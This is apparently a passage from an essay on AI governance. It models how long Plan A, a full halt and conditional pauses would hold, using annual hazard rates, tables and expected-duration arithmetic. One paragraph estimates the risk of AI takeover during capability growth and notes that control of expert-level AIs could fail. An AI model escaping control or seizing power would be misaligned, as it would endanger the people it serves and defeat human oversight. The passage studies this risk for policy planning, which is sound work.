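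Some supporters of a very long halt want to use the time to make people more intelligent, so that a wiser generation could decide about superintelligence. One of the scenario's authors estimated that raising the whole population's intelligence by a large amount would take at least about 40 years. If a halt had a 48% risk of declining in each decade, it would have about a 7% chance of remaining intact that long. If its hazard followed the falling curve for Plan A and then stayed at 0.037, the chance would be 17%. Enhancing fewer people could be quicker, though the author doubted that more intelligent people would necessarily be less inclined to race.

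### Estimates that would decide between the plans

Plan A and a full halt differ in how long they need to last and in how much each year achieves. The next table compares a ten-year Plan A with a thirty-year halt, using illustrative hazards that are constant and the same for both. Thirty years is the low end of Lifland's preferred range for reaching superintelligence under a very durable halt. The last column shows how much safety progress an average year of Plan A must produce, relative to a year of the halt, for the totals to be equal.

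| Hazard a year | Expected years of Plan A | Expected years of the halt | Progress needed per year of Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.1 | 22.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.05 | 7.9 | 15.5 | 2.0 times |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 1.2 times |

The halt looks better when agreements are durable. This fits Lifland's view that a very low risk of decline would make the two plans close in value, with Plan S possibly ahead. The halt's longer term is worth less if halts are more fragile. For example, if Plan A has a hazard of 0.065 and the halt has twice that, the thirty-year halt lasts 7.5 years on average and the ten-year Plan A lasts 7.3.

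But the required advantage is small throughout the table. Lifland estimates that Plan A would produce the equivalent of a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 in Plan D. If AIs can reliably do even a small part of the important research, a year of Plan A would easily be worth more than two and a half years of a halt. A short and fragile halt could still be better if they can't do the hardest part at all. An estimate of how much trustworthy alignment research AIs can do would therefore settle more of this dispute than a better estimate of the hazard.

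The risk of a disaster during the climb could outweigh that advantage. Lifland's 72% again gives a rough estimate of the risk. If Plan A deals that break down avoid a takeover half the time, deals that stay intact must avoid it 92% of the time, leaving an 8% risk of takeover even when the agreement holds. A complete halt would have almost no such risk while it held, except from secret projects. Someone who thinks control of expert-level AIs would often fail should put Plan A's risk much higher and prefer the halt, even if the halt seems likely to collapse within a few years.

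Expected holding time also depends on how likely each deal is to be adopted. If Plan A has a 3% to 15% chance of adoption, its expected holding time falls from 6.8 years to between two and a half months and a year. Some defenders of Plan S think that a simple ban would be much easier to achieve than continuous, expert regulation. If the ban were twice as likely to be adopted as Plan A but lasted half as long, its expected holding time would be the same.

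### Short pauses and conditional ones

The risk of a breakdown matters far less for short pauses than for long ones. Alexander distinguishes the decades-long global pause in *Against SURA* from a short pause by the leading companies. At a high illustrative hazard of 0.5 a year, a six-month company pause would last 5.3 months on average, whereas a thirty-year global pause would last two years. Companies planning the short pause can mostly ignore durability and concentrate on how much delay six months would cause. For governments planning the long one, durability matters more than almost anything else, and they could learn little about it from a successful company pause.

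A short pause could become a long one if it were conditional on others joining. One country might stop for six months and continue only if its rivals agreed to a joint pause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they agree, and that the joint pause would have a nominal length of ten years and a hazard of 0.1. Ignoring the small risk of an early collapse, the expected holding time is

0.5 + 0.3 × 6.32 = 2.4 years.

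The most likely result is still a pause of only six months, because the chance that the pause continues drops to 30% on the day the rivals must decide. The condition limits the first country's risk from stopping alone, which should make it more willing to pause.

Asking the rivals for twenty years instead of ten would add about eight months to the expected holding time if it did not affect whether they joined. The gain would disappear if the longer demand lowered their chance of joining from 30% to 22%. Raising that chance from 30% to 40% while still asking for ten years would add nearly as much time as the extra decade.
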